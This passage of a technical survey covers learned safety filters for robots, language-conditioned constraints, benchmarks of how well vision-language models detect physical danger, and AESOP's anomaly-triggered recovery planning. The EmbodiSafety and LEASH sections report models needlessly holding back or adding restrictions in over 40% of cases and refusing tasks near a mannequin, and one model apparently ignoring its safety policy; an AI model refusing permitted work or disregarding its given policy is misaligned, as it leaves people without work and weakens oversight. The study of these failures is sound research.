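The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can warn of a failure. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure *k* steps ahead, where it drops to −1 and stays there. The present state's target value is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only if the failure is at most 68 steps away, and with γ = 0.9 only if it is at most 6 steps away. Designers therefore set the threshold for intervention, ε, above zero, which also allows for errors in the critic. Nakamura and colleagues used ε =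 0.3 on their real robot, which would extend the warning in the γ = 0.99 example from 68 steps to 104.

They first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, few enough to compute the exact solution on a grid. The learned filter received only images and the car's heading. It classed 0.3% of all states as safe that were unsafe in the exact solution, and it made the opposite error in 2.1%. In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The filter reduced toppling from 36% of runs to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%.

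The researchers then tested the filter on a real arm with a bag of Skittles. One policy, trained to lift the bag by its closed end, spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Only one sweet spilled in three of those four runs. This switching filter acts at the last moment, but in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the same kind of critic serves as a barrier function, so the filter can correct the motion gradually.

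A world model can predict only the kinds of outcome in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues included 150 recordings of the robot spilling Skittles in theirs. Their filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a more extreme case. They trained a world model on a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they simulated driving into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions will rate the movement as safe. To address this, they train several predictors and add states where the predictions differ strongly to the failure set.

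### A picture of what to avoid

Nakamura and colleagues' filter avoids one kind of failure and must be retrained to avoid another. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) train a single critic whose second input is an image specifying the constraint. To keep a sweeping robot from pushing sweets into a corner of the table, the user supplies a photograph of sweets in that corner.

The margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to the photograph's, and a state counts as a failure if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Comparing the latent states directly worked badly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another small network, a projector, to extract the relevant features. In a simulated car task, the filter wrongly marked 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it. During training, any image in the world model's data could serve as the constraint,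 so the critic learned to handle many constraints at once.

In the simulation, this flexibility did not make the filter less safe. From starting points where the car could stay safe, AnySafe's backup policy kept it safe in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single obstacle. On a real arm, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three separate filters, each trained for one region of the table. When they supplied a photograph of sweets lying between two of those regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

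The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that chooses a cut-off from labelled examples. At the 90% level, at least nine in ten pairs of images that show the same failure should count as similar. But the filter applies this threshold to the critic's output, and the calibration does not cover the critic's own errors. The method also handles only images like those in the world model's training data.

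A photograph doesn't show which of its features matter. A photograph of sweets in a corner could mean that the corner is off limits, that sweets are, or that the table should never look untidy. AnySafe resolves this ambiguity in advance by training the projector on the positions of the objects, whereas a sentence can name the relevant object directly.

### From a sentence to a safety score

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a critic that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle". They show that adding the constraint to the robot policy's own instructions is unreliable. When π0.5, the vision-language-action policy that most of the previous section's filters protect, was told not to hit or grasp any object, it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

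The filter nevertheless uses π0.5's vision-language component, because that component already processes text, images from two cameras and the arm's position together. It produces 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which Tabbara and colleagues average into a single vector and pass to the critic and the actor. Changing the constraint text changes this vector, so the same scene can receive different safety scores.

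Averaging the 968 vectors keeps the input small but can blur details, possibly including the position of a bottle. A change in only one vector shifts the average by about a thousandth of that change. The researchers also tried a network that learns which vectors to emphasize. It improved some results, but storing all the vectors for training would take about 740 GB instead of 0.8 GB.

If the critic scores the proposed action at or above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the filter samples up to 200 alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the proposed action. If none passes, it uses the actor's action. Each step takes about 220 ms with sampling, but the robot needs a command every 50 ms, so the simulator had to wait for the filter. Using the actor's action directly takes 43 ms.

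The critic also needs a margin to learn from, and here language plays no part. Tabbara and colleagues calculated the margin from the simulator's exact record of the scene:

h = distance from the arm to the nearest named obstacle − 2 cm

The distance includes anything the arm is holding. The researchers considered asking a VLM which images showed a failure, but none of the eleven they tested was reliable enough. The filter therefore learns which object a sentence refers to, but their formula defines what counts as harming it. A constraint such as "don't spill the wine" would need another source of labels, as would training on a real robot, which has no exact record of distances.

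### Fewer collisions, much less work done

The tests used three simulated tasks. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe it wipes dirt off a table. In both, it must avoid one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. In Stack Blocks, the text names the block to pick up next. The nominal policies were simple programmed controllers that ignored the constraints.

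The researchers compared the general filter with specialized filters, one for each object or block. They also trained versions that received exact positions from the simulator and a numerical code for the constraint instead of images and text. For Safe Wipe, the table gives the average share of dirt removed. Each figure comes from 50 scenes.

| Input | Filter | Safe Grab: success | Safe Grab: collisions | Safe Wipe: dirt removed | Safe Wipe: collisions |
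|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Exact positions | specialized | 62% | 48% | 15% | 18% |
| Exact positions | general | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |
| Cameras and text | specialized | 54% | 56% | 6% | 58% |
| Cameras and text | general | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |

With cameras and text, the general filter reduced collisions in Safe Grab from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In Safe Wipe, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the arm wiped away about a tenth as much dirt as before. The wiping controller followed a fixed plan, so the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle and made no progress. A controller that could choose another route might lose less performance.

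The versions with exact positions help separate errors in learning from errors in perception. In Safe Grab, the general filter's collision rate was 46% whether it received exact positions or cameras and text, so better cameras would probably not have reduced it. Poor perception mainly lowered the robot's task success. In Safe Wipe, the collision rate was 48% with exact positions and 72% with cameras and text, which suggests that perception and language added 24 percentage points. The specialized filters had a rate of 18% with exact positions, so much of the 48% seems to come from making one network cover every constraint.

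Tabbara and colleagues name a different main cause. In many failures, the arm and the obstacle overlapped in the camera image, and without depth information the filter couldn't tell whether they were touching. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent filters assume the latent state contains everything relevant to the constraint. The overlap may explain many failures, but it can't explain why using exact positions instead of images left just as many collisions in Safe Grab. Tabbara and colleagues also describe a failure that could occur with either input: when two obstacles stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

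The general filter did better at stacking, as this table shows. "Right order" means every block the robot grasped was the one named in the text.

| Input | Filter | Three blocks: right order | Three blocks: finished | Four blocks: right order | Four blocks: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | specialized | 80% | 28% | 92% | 18% |
| Exact positions | general | 82% | 48% | 94% | 14% |
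| Cameras and text | specialized | 74% | 34% | 50% | 2% |
| Cameras and text | general | 80% | 52% | 64% | 0% |

Without a filter, all these figures were zero, because the controller always reached for the nearest block and the researchers made sure that block was the wrong one. A single filter may benefit here because the constraints differ only in the block they name. But this task hardly tests safety in the usual sense, because the failure set contains every state in which the gripper is not at the right block. The robot therefore starts inside the failure set, and the filter has to guide it out. The filter also did not protect the blocks already stacked, which the arm sometimes knocked over.

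### Does the wording matter?

A filter could reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from everything. Tabbara and colleagues checked for this by placing two objects in each scene and naming only one as an obstacle. They ran the controller twice, steering the arm towards a different object each time. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. In Safe Wipe, the figures were 56% and 38%. The filter therefore responded to the sentence, though it also blocked many harmless contacts.

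In Safe Grab, the filter barely distinguished the named object from the unnamed one when the objects, such as a moka pot, were absent from its training data. The arm touched the unnamed object in 60% of runs and the named one in 52%. In Safe Wipe, the figures were 70% and 56%. The researchers describe this as partial transfer, but the gap of eight percentage points in Safe Grab is too small to rely on. The objects were new only to the critic and the actor, since π0.5's own training data probably included similar ones.

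New colours caused less trouble. With three blocks, two of them in unfamiliar colours, the robot kept to the right order in 82% of runs. The other variations tested how the filter used the words:

- When the blocks were cylinders in new colours and the text correctly said "cylinder", the order was right in 72% of runs.
- When the text wrongly said "cube" for the same cylinders, the figure was 64%.
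- When a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, so that only the shape could identify the target, it was 62%.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape, but the evidence for shape is weak. One of the three blocks is the base of the stack, so the robot's first choice is between the other two, and choosing at random would be right about half the time.

A wrong word can also make it unclear what the filter should do. If someone says "grasp the red cube" and the only red object is a cylinder, they may have used the wrong word, or the cube may be missing. The filter can't ask which, whereas Feng and colleagues' system, which turns instructions into a short form, can request clarification before it acts.

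### A critic used only during training

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the same kind of critic to retrain a vision-language-action policy, which then runs without a filter. During training, the critic scores the safety of the policy's action in each observed situation. If the score is above a threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to choose actions with a higher safety score.

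The usual approach instead subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward throughout training. In a simulated navigation task using the same critic for both methods, the robot reached its goal without any violation 54% of the time with the gate, compared with 33% with a penalty.

Unlike Tabbara and colleagues, Tayal and Nambi get their training margins from a VLM. They reject its free-form judgments as "too noisy and inconsistent", so they ask it to score specific hazards from 0 to 1 against written descriptions. For the navigation task, the basic version has five questions, including how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A program adds up the scores with fixed weights that total 19. If closeness scores 0.6 with a weight of 5, heading 0.6 with a weight of 4, and lack of room to manoeuvre 0.3 with a weight of 3, the total risk is 6.3. The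 program then converts this total into a margin:

ℓ = −(a × total + b)

It chooses *a* and *b* so that the margins fit a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

The scores were still poor at identifying danger. When a random unsafe image was compared with a random safe one, the best version gave the unsafe image the worse score 61% of the time on difficult navigation images and 55% of the time in a set of simulated homes. Guessing would give 50%. The 55% figure may understate the model's ability, because every image from an unsafe run counted as unsafe, even those from before anything went wrong.

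Even so, the trained policies' average success rate across five simulated tasks was 13 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, an earlier method based on penalties. Tayal and Nambi state that safety costs fell by 57% on average, but the reductions in their results table average about 47%. In the navigation task, the robot spent an average of 6.9 time steps per run too close to an obstacle, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA.

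It isn't clear how much the VLM's judgment contributed. In the navigation task, a smaller VLM with less accurate scores led to almost the same result, with a success rate of 56% instead of 54% and a cost (lower is safer) of 7.59 instead of 6.90. Replacing the graded scores with a simple collision signal lowered success to 31% but also lowered the cost to 2.80.

Running without a filter saves time, but then nothing checks the policy's actions in unfamiliar situations. The safety rules are also fixed once training ends, so a user can't add one by writing a sentence.

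### What a learned critic guarantees

A learned critic only estimates the exact value function, so a positive score does not prove that an action is safe. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, and that their system lacks formal assurances. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the written constraint. Tayal and Nambi call their safety claims empirical.

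Calibration can add a statistical guarantee. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) set the threshold using hazardous actions held out from training. With at least 19 such actions, they can keep the probability of accepting a new hazardous action at or below 5%, and with 99, at or below 1%. The guarantee holds for any critic, but a poor one will usually reject more safe actions.

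If a safe scene and an unsafe one produce the same latent state, no critic can tell them apart, so the filter can reject the dangerous action only by rejecting the harmless one too. In Mootz and colleagues' navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels led to the fewest unnecessary refusals. Tabbara and colleagues instead use π0.5's existing features, which may be one reason their filter reduces task success so much.

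The statistical guarantee also has conditions. New hazards must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which is not the case when a user names a moka pot to a filter calibrated on milk boxes and wine bottles. The backup policy must also keep the robot safe after a refusal, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the policy steers away from one obstacle and into another.

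## How well language models recognize dangerous states

Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs and rejected all of them as a source of training labels for their filter. They evaluated the models' judgments alone, without a filter or robot policy that could hide errors.

Judging whether a state is dangerous takes up to three abilities. The first is general knowledge, such as that a cup of water above a laptop is a hazard. The second is perception, such as detecting that the cup in an image is currently above the laptop. The third, needed to supply a filter with a failure set, is specifying where the danger begins, in centimetres or seconds. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another, but benchmark scores often combine them.

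### Danger described in words

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well models recognize physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which is based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model picks the most likely injury from four options, rates its severity, and judges whether a proposed action would help.

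GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate when judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of any injury that could still follow it. These lower scores matter more for a robot, because it has to choose between actions.

The written scenarios state the relevant facts. GPT-4o had similar help when it found 99% of the correct constraints for Brunke and colleagues' robot arm, because it was given the names of the objects. ASIMOV-2.0 also includes 287 generated video clips, in which the model has to find the facts itself. Accuracy in recognizing risks was lower on the videos than on the text scenarios, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points for GPT-5, and much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, some leading models therefore could not reliably detect in video many dangers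 that they could recognize from a written description.

### Five hundred frames from a simulator

Tabbara and colleagues ran the policy π0.5 without a filter on 5,000 simulated tasks, on tables where a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book stood in the way. At least one violation occurred in 88.6% of the recordings. From these recordings they drew 250 frames that showed a failure and 250 that did not. Each VLM received views from a fixed camera and the robot's wrist, together with a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to answer "failure" or "not failure".

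A frame counted as a failure if the arm was touching the named object, directly or through something it held or pushed, or if the object had toppled. Contact was read from the simulator's logs, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe frames passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
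| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Five other open models | 0–9.2% | 98–100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind released for robots in April 2026, was the best model overall but still missed more than four failures in ten. Two of the open models answered "not failure" for every frame. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures, but mostly because it answered "failure" so readily; it also flagged almost two thirds of the safe frames.

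The prompt stated the constraint and explained what counts as a violation, so the models needed little knowledge of danger, and the test mainly measures whether they can see a violation. The recordings are only 256 pixels wide, which can make it hard to tell whether a gripper is touching a bottle or is a centimetre in front of it. Tabbara and colleagues do not report separate results for touched and toppled objects. A model that only notices toppled bottles would be of little use to a filter, which has to act before the bottle falls.

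Their other tests also suggest weak perception. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 correctly identified the object the gripper was holding 74.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46.0% of the time. They correctly identified the object closest to the gripper 73.0% and 52.2% of the time, respectively. A model that can't tell what the arm is holding will have trouble judging whether the held object is touching the bottle.

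Comparing two frames was no easier for the models than judging one. GPT-5.5 picked the safer frame in 65.2% of pairs and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 57.8%; guessing would give 50%. Some comparisons were subtle, such as which of two safe frames showed a wider gap. Even perfect rankings would not define a failure set, because the safer of two states may still be a failure.

Short clips did not help either. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 detected 37.6% of the ten-frame clips that contained a failure, and GPT-5.5 detected 36.0%. A clip counted as a failure if even one frame showed a failure, so clips may have been harder to classify than single frames. But about two thirds of the 276 clips contained a failure, so labeling every clip a failure would have been more accurate than any of the models.

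### Ten failures in a thousand states

Half the frames in the test were failures, but a working robot is usually in a safe state. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 states are failures. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would catch 56.4% of the 10, or about 6, and miss about 4. It would also flag 4.8% of the 990 safe states, or about 48, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

| Model | Failures missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Alarms that are real |
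|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 4.4 | 48 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 87 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.5 | 222 | 2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 1.4 | 638 | 1% |

A model that labeled every state "not failure" would be correct on about 99% of these states, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is correct on only about 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare failures are. With one failure in 1,000 states, only about one alarm in 86 would be real.

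Misses do more damage to a filter than false alarms. A miss gives a failed state a positive margin, and because the Bellman equation uses the value of the best state the robot can reach next, the failed state can look like a way out of danger. For example, if the model labels frames safe when the gripper is leaning against the bottle, the filter may push the arm against the bottle to move it away from the milk carton. A false alarm usually causes only a detour or an unfinished task.

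The person using the robot will mostly notice the false alarms. If the robot checks its state once a second, it will raise a false alarm about every 21 seconds on average and react to a real failure about every three minutes. The false alarms would probably come in bursts, because successive images look alike. An owner who tires of them may switch the filter off, and it would then miss all ten failures.

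Tabbara and colleagues conclude that VLMs may be useful as weak annotators, whose imperfect labels a program could learn from, but that their raw answers should not define a filter's failure set.

### Newer models and unnecessary caution

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that were not among the eleven, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on generated images of robots at work. Both models came out in September 2026. For each image and instruction, the model had to choose between proceeding, refusing, asking a question, and proceeding under stated restrictions.

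| Model | Proceeded when it should not have | Held back or added restrictions needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% |

These errors are on the side of caution, unlike those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which missed 44% of the failures and raised false alarms on only 5% of the safe frames. Both the models and the tasks differed between the two tests. EmbodiSafety tests whether a model can tell that a request calls for precautions, which it can often do from general knowledge about knives or electricity. The simulator frames test whether it can detect that two objects are touching. The newest models' caution on EmbodiSafety therefore doesn't show that they would miss fewer contacts.

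The models usually identified the hazard correctly. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right kind of response to an image, its answer also passed the check on the reason for the risk about 96% of the time, though tasks that were safe to carry out passed this check automatically. It then proposed adequate handling in about 81% of those cases. The two text models in LIBERO-Safety did much worse, with even the better one accepting most of the hardest unsafe instructions, but the two benchmarks use different tasks.

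### A cat in the laundry basket

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboRisk, a benchmark in which the models control a robot arm themselves, so a misjudgment can cause an accident. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In 15 of the simulated tasks, a hazard appears after the robot has lifted something, and the robot should stop. For example, a cat jumps into the laundry basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell, or a hand reaches for food on the plate where it is about to put a knife. The benchmark also counts situations as harm if they would probably have caused damage had nobody intervened.

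The table shows results for these execution-time hazards, with 45 runs per model and condition. LEASH is a set of checks that the researchers added to the models.

| Model | Harm | Harm with LEASH | Safe stop | Safe stop with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 0% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.9% | 0% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.8% | 20.0% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8% | 17.8% | 15.6% | 64.4% |

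Without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in only one of 45 runs, so it must usually have noticed the hazard in time. But a cat in a basket is easier to see than a gripper touching a bottle. Claude Opus 5.5 was too expensive to test in simulation. On the physical arm, it stopped safely in both tasks of this kind, with and without LEASH, but two tasks are too few to judge it.

The models did worse when the hazard was visible from the start. In tasks that required a safer plan, such as moving a cup to a coaster on the other side of a laptop, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 31.7% of simulated runs. On the physical arm, it also carried a cup of milk over a power strip. GPT-6 Astra would surely say that liquids damage electronics if asked, but nothing prompted it to consider this. Brunke and colleagues' system avoids this problem by querying its language model about every pair of objects.

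You can't always tell from the outcome of a run which ability failed. When Claude Opus 5.5 was told to put a phone in a bowl, it dropped the phone in even though the bowl had water in it. The model may have overlooked the water, or it may have seen the water but not considered what it would do to the phone.

### What the LEASH gates changed

LEASH gives the controlling model a written safety policy and adds three gates. The task gate checks the instruction, the action gate checks each proposed movement, and the commit gate checks the robot again just before it opens its gripper or pours. At each gate, a fast decision model called Jev takes the current camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low at the action or commit gate, the controlling model must try another approach or stop.

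Across all simulated tasks, LEASH reduced the share of runs that caused harm from 11.2% to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, from 18.5% to 1.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share fell from 9.1% to 5.8%, but harm from execution-time hazards did not fall. Zhu and colleagues report that this model sometimes appeared to ignore the policy. On the physical arm, four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, caused no harm in 13 runs each with LEASH. However, a model that causes harm in 20% of runs has about a 5% chance of causing none in 13 runs.

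Much of the improvement may come from the policy. One of its 13 rules forbids carrying open containers of liquid over things that must stay dry, which is the hazard in several of the tasks. The models with LEASH were therefore given a rule that the other models had to think of themselves. The researchers did not test the policy and the gates separately. In their logs, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest on their own.

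More than 99.9% of the actions the other two gates approved for these two models were safe. But the models rarely proposed an unsafe action, so a gate that approved everything might have scored nearly as well. The robot never carried out the rejected actions, so nobody knows how many were dangerous. When GPT-6 Luna controlled the robot, the action gate approved at least 25 unsafe actions.

The commit gate is also more lenient than the action gate, approving any score above 0.3 rather than 0.5, even though it checks the steps that are hardest to undo. During a long movement, no gate checks the arm between the start and the release or pouring, so avoiding a hand that appears in the arm's path depends on the controlling model detecting it.

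The physical tests also showed unnecessary caution. None of the models completed either task next to a person, who was represented by a mannequin. The tasks were to move a cleaver around a hand and to place a knife near one. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had declined started work at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 30 of 36 similar runs without LEASH.

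### Where the danger begins

A gate's yes-or-no answer doesn't show where the failure set ends. The video clips in ASIMOV-2.0 come closer to testing this, because the model has to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. In reachability terms, this is the moment before the scene enters the backward reachable tube. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second. In 0.75 seconds, a cart moving at 1 m/s covers three quarters of its stopping distance. People also find the moment hard to identify, and Jindal and colleagues kept only clips for which the raters' answers had a standard deviation below one second.

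*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the successor to the best of the eleven models has improved at related tasks. The new model identifies when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It also follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor, and it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close. Tabbara and colleagues did not test the new model, so these gains don't show how many of their 250 failures it would catch.

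Boundaries in space have received less attention. In the image part of ASIMOV-2.0, a model reads a restriction, such as a weight limit, and points to the objects the robot may handle. The models broke the restriction in 38.6% to 75% of cases, but the task only asks them to choose objects. In July, Parada (2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's controller, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These abilities are useful for a supervisor, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can state how far a cup of water has to stay from a laptop.

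Some boundaries don't follow the outline of any object. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well away from the pitcher and still pull it off the table. The limit is how far the lamp can move before the cord tightens, so a forbidden region around the pitcher would not prevent the accident. To test whether models can identify such limits, researchers would have to ask them for that distance and compare their answers with measurements.

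## Staying safe while the language model is still answering

A robot can respond to a semantic hazard only after a model has recognized it. If the answer takes τ seconds and the robot keeps moving at speed *v*, it travels a distance *vτ* before it begins to brake. It therefore has to observe the hazard from at least this far away:

distance needed = vτ + v²/(2a)

For the cart from the first section, which brakes at *a* = 0.5 m/s², a delay of 3 s at 1 m/s turns a stopping distance of 1 m into 4 m. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, use the same relation to limit how fast an air taxi may descend. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles at a distance *D*, the highest safe speed is

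v_max = √((aτ)² + 2aD) − aτ

The table applies both formulas to the cart.

| Delay | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Highest safe speed if the hazard is visible from 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.16 s | 1.2 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.0 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 3 s | 4.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 19 s | 20 m | 0.2 m/s |

These figures apply only if the hazard stands still. If it approaches, its speed adds to the robot's, as *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) explains for small drones. A person walking towards the cart at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m during a 3 s delay and the 2 s the cart then needs to brake, so the two must start at least 11 m apart.

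### Running the model in the background

Most recent systems run the language model in a separate thread, so the control loop never waits for it. Chen and Chandra's robot updates its commands 60 times a second, using the latest valid caution score while the next one is being computed. They cite an earlier navigation system that waited for its model and needed about 6.2 s per decision. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a fast planner keeps proposing short paths, and a VLM chooses among them. The chosen path may be out of date by the time the answer arrives, so the program can replace it with the most similar current one. If there is no valid answer, the robot relies on the planner and stops conservatively.

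A separate thread prevents the robot from freezing or driving blindly into a wall, but it doesn't shorten the distance in the formula. In 3 s, a cart with a 60 Hz controller makes 180 decisions, none of which accounts for the puddle. In Santos and colleagues' late-command test, the robot entered the forbidden area although its controller never paused.

A faster signal shortens the distance. Park and colleagues read a policy's attention in 0.8 ms, and one pass through the vision-language component in Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes about 42 ms. But neither method gives the model time to reason in writing about an unfamiliar scene. The robot needs a way to stay safe while the model does that.

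### AESOP: a quick alarm and a slow decision

The fast-and-slow design for this problem comes from AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) present in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. Other systems, particularly for driving, also pair a slow model with a fast planner, but according to *Patronus* (2026), they call the slow model at a fixed rate, continuously or after a failure. AESOP calls it when a quick check finds something unusual, and its controller reserves time for the reply.

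The quick check compares the present scene with scenes in which the robot has worked reliably. An object detector, OWL-ViT, lists what the camera shows, for example "drone on the red box". A small language model, MPNet, converts this list and a description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each stored embedding of a past observation, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity, so a scene unlike any of the past observations gets a high score.

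To set the threshold, the program scores each past observation against all the others. If 95% of them have a match with a similarity of at least 0.90, the threshold is −0.90, and a new scene whose best match is 0.84 triggers an alarm. Because the other 5% fall below that similarity, the threshold also flags about one in twenty ordinary scenes.

Detection and embedding together take 53 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone, so the check can run almost 20 times a second. In a written test about air taxis, the check classified 93% of the scenes correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 did not have the robot's past observations, which probably explains much of the difference.

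An unusual scene isn't necessarily dangerous, so after an alarm a larger language model selects whether to continue the task or go to one of several recovery regions. Engineers define these regions in advance, such as an alternative landing site or a zone where the drone can hover. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with written reasoning chose recovery in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 took 18.9 s on average, while GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s. The real drone planned only 10 s ahead, so Sinha and colleagues had to use the less accurate model.

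### Plans that branch after the answer arrives

AESOP's predictive controller calculates several plans at every step. One pursues the task, and each of the others ends in a different recovery region within *T* steps. Two constraints tie the plans together:

- The task plan and all the recovery plans begin with the same action.
- All the recovery plans share the same actions for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take.

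The recovery plans therefore form a tree with a common trunk and one branch per region. The first constraint stops the robot from taking any step towards its goal that would leave it without a recovery. After an alarm, the second constraint keeps every region in the tree reachable until the reply comes. At every step, the controller recalculates the plans and shortens both *K* and *T* by one. The robot usually slows down, because a fast robot loses options sooner. If the model finds the anomaly harmless, the robot speeds up again.

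Sinha and colleagues prove three results about this controller. The robot always obeys the constraints on its state and actions, at least one recovery region is always reachable, and if the model chooses a region, the robot is inside it no later than T + 1 steps after the alarm and can stay there. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The motion model is exact.
- A set of feasible plans exists at the start.
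- The robot can remain in each recovery region indefinitely.
- The reply arrives within *K* steps.

The argument is the same as for predictive filters with a terminal set, with the recovery regions as the terminal sets. During the wait, the controller can always follow the rest of the trunk, so every branch is still available at the end.

However, the state constraints include only hazards that the controller has already mapped. They don't include the object that triggered the alarm, because nobody yet knows where it is or whether it matters, so the trunk could pass through it. For example, a cart that is allowed to recover by stopping anywhere in the corridor could keep rolling while it waits for the model's answer and stop in the puddle. The drone tests avoid this problem because the hazard is at the landing site, which the drone has no reason to approach during recovery.

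### Five hundred queries

To choose *K* for the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries and timed the replies. The replies took 3.1 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85 s. The times formed two clusters, and a few replies were much slower. The researchers set *K* to 4.3 s, which was long enough for 95% of the queries. No reply exceeded this limit in their flights, but the theorem requires every reply to arrive in time, and about 25 of the 500 test replies did not. If delays are independent, the chance of at least one late reply in a day with ten alarms would be about 40%.

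Simulations compared AESOP with two simpler controllers in 500 scenarios. In each, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the drone had to reach the region the language model chose.

| Controller | Keeps recovery plans ready | Allows for the delay | Reached the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a recovery after the reply | no | no | 15% |
| Fallback-safe controller | yes | no | 23% |
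| AESOP | yes | yes | 100% |

The small gap between the first two rows shows that recovery plans help little if they expire before the reply arrives. The 100% mainly confirms the theorem, because the simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions. It assumed replies took at most 1.5 s, about half the average the researchers later measured. A run also counted as a success if it reached the region the model chose, even if that choice was poor.

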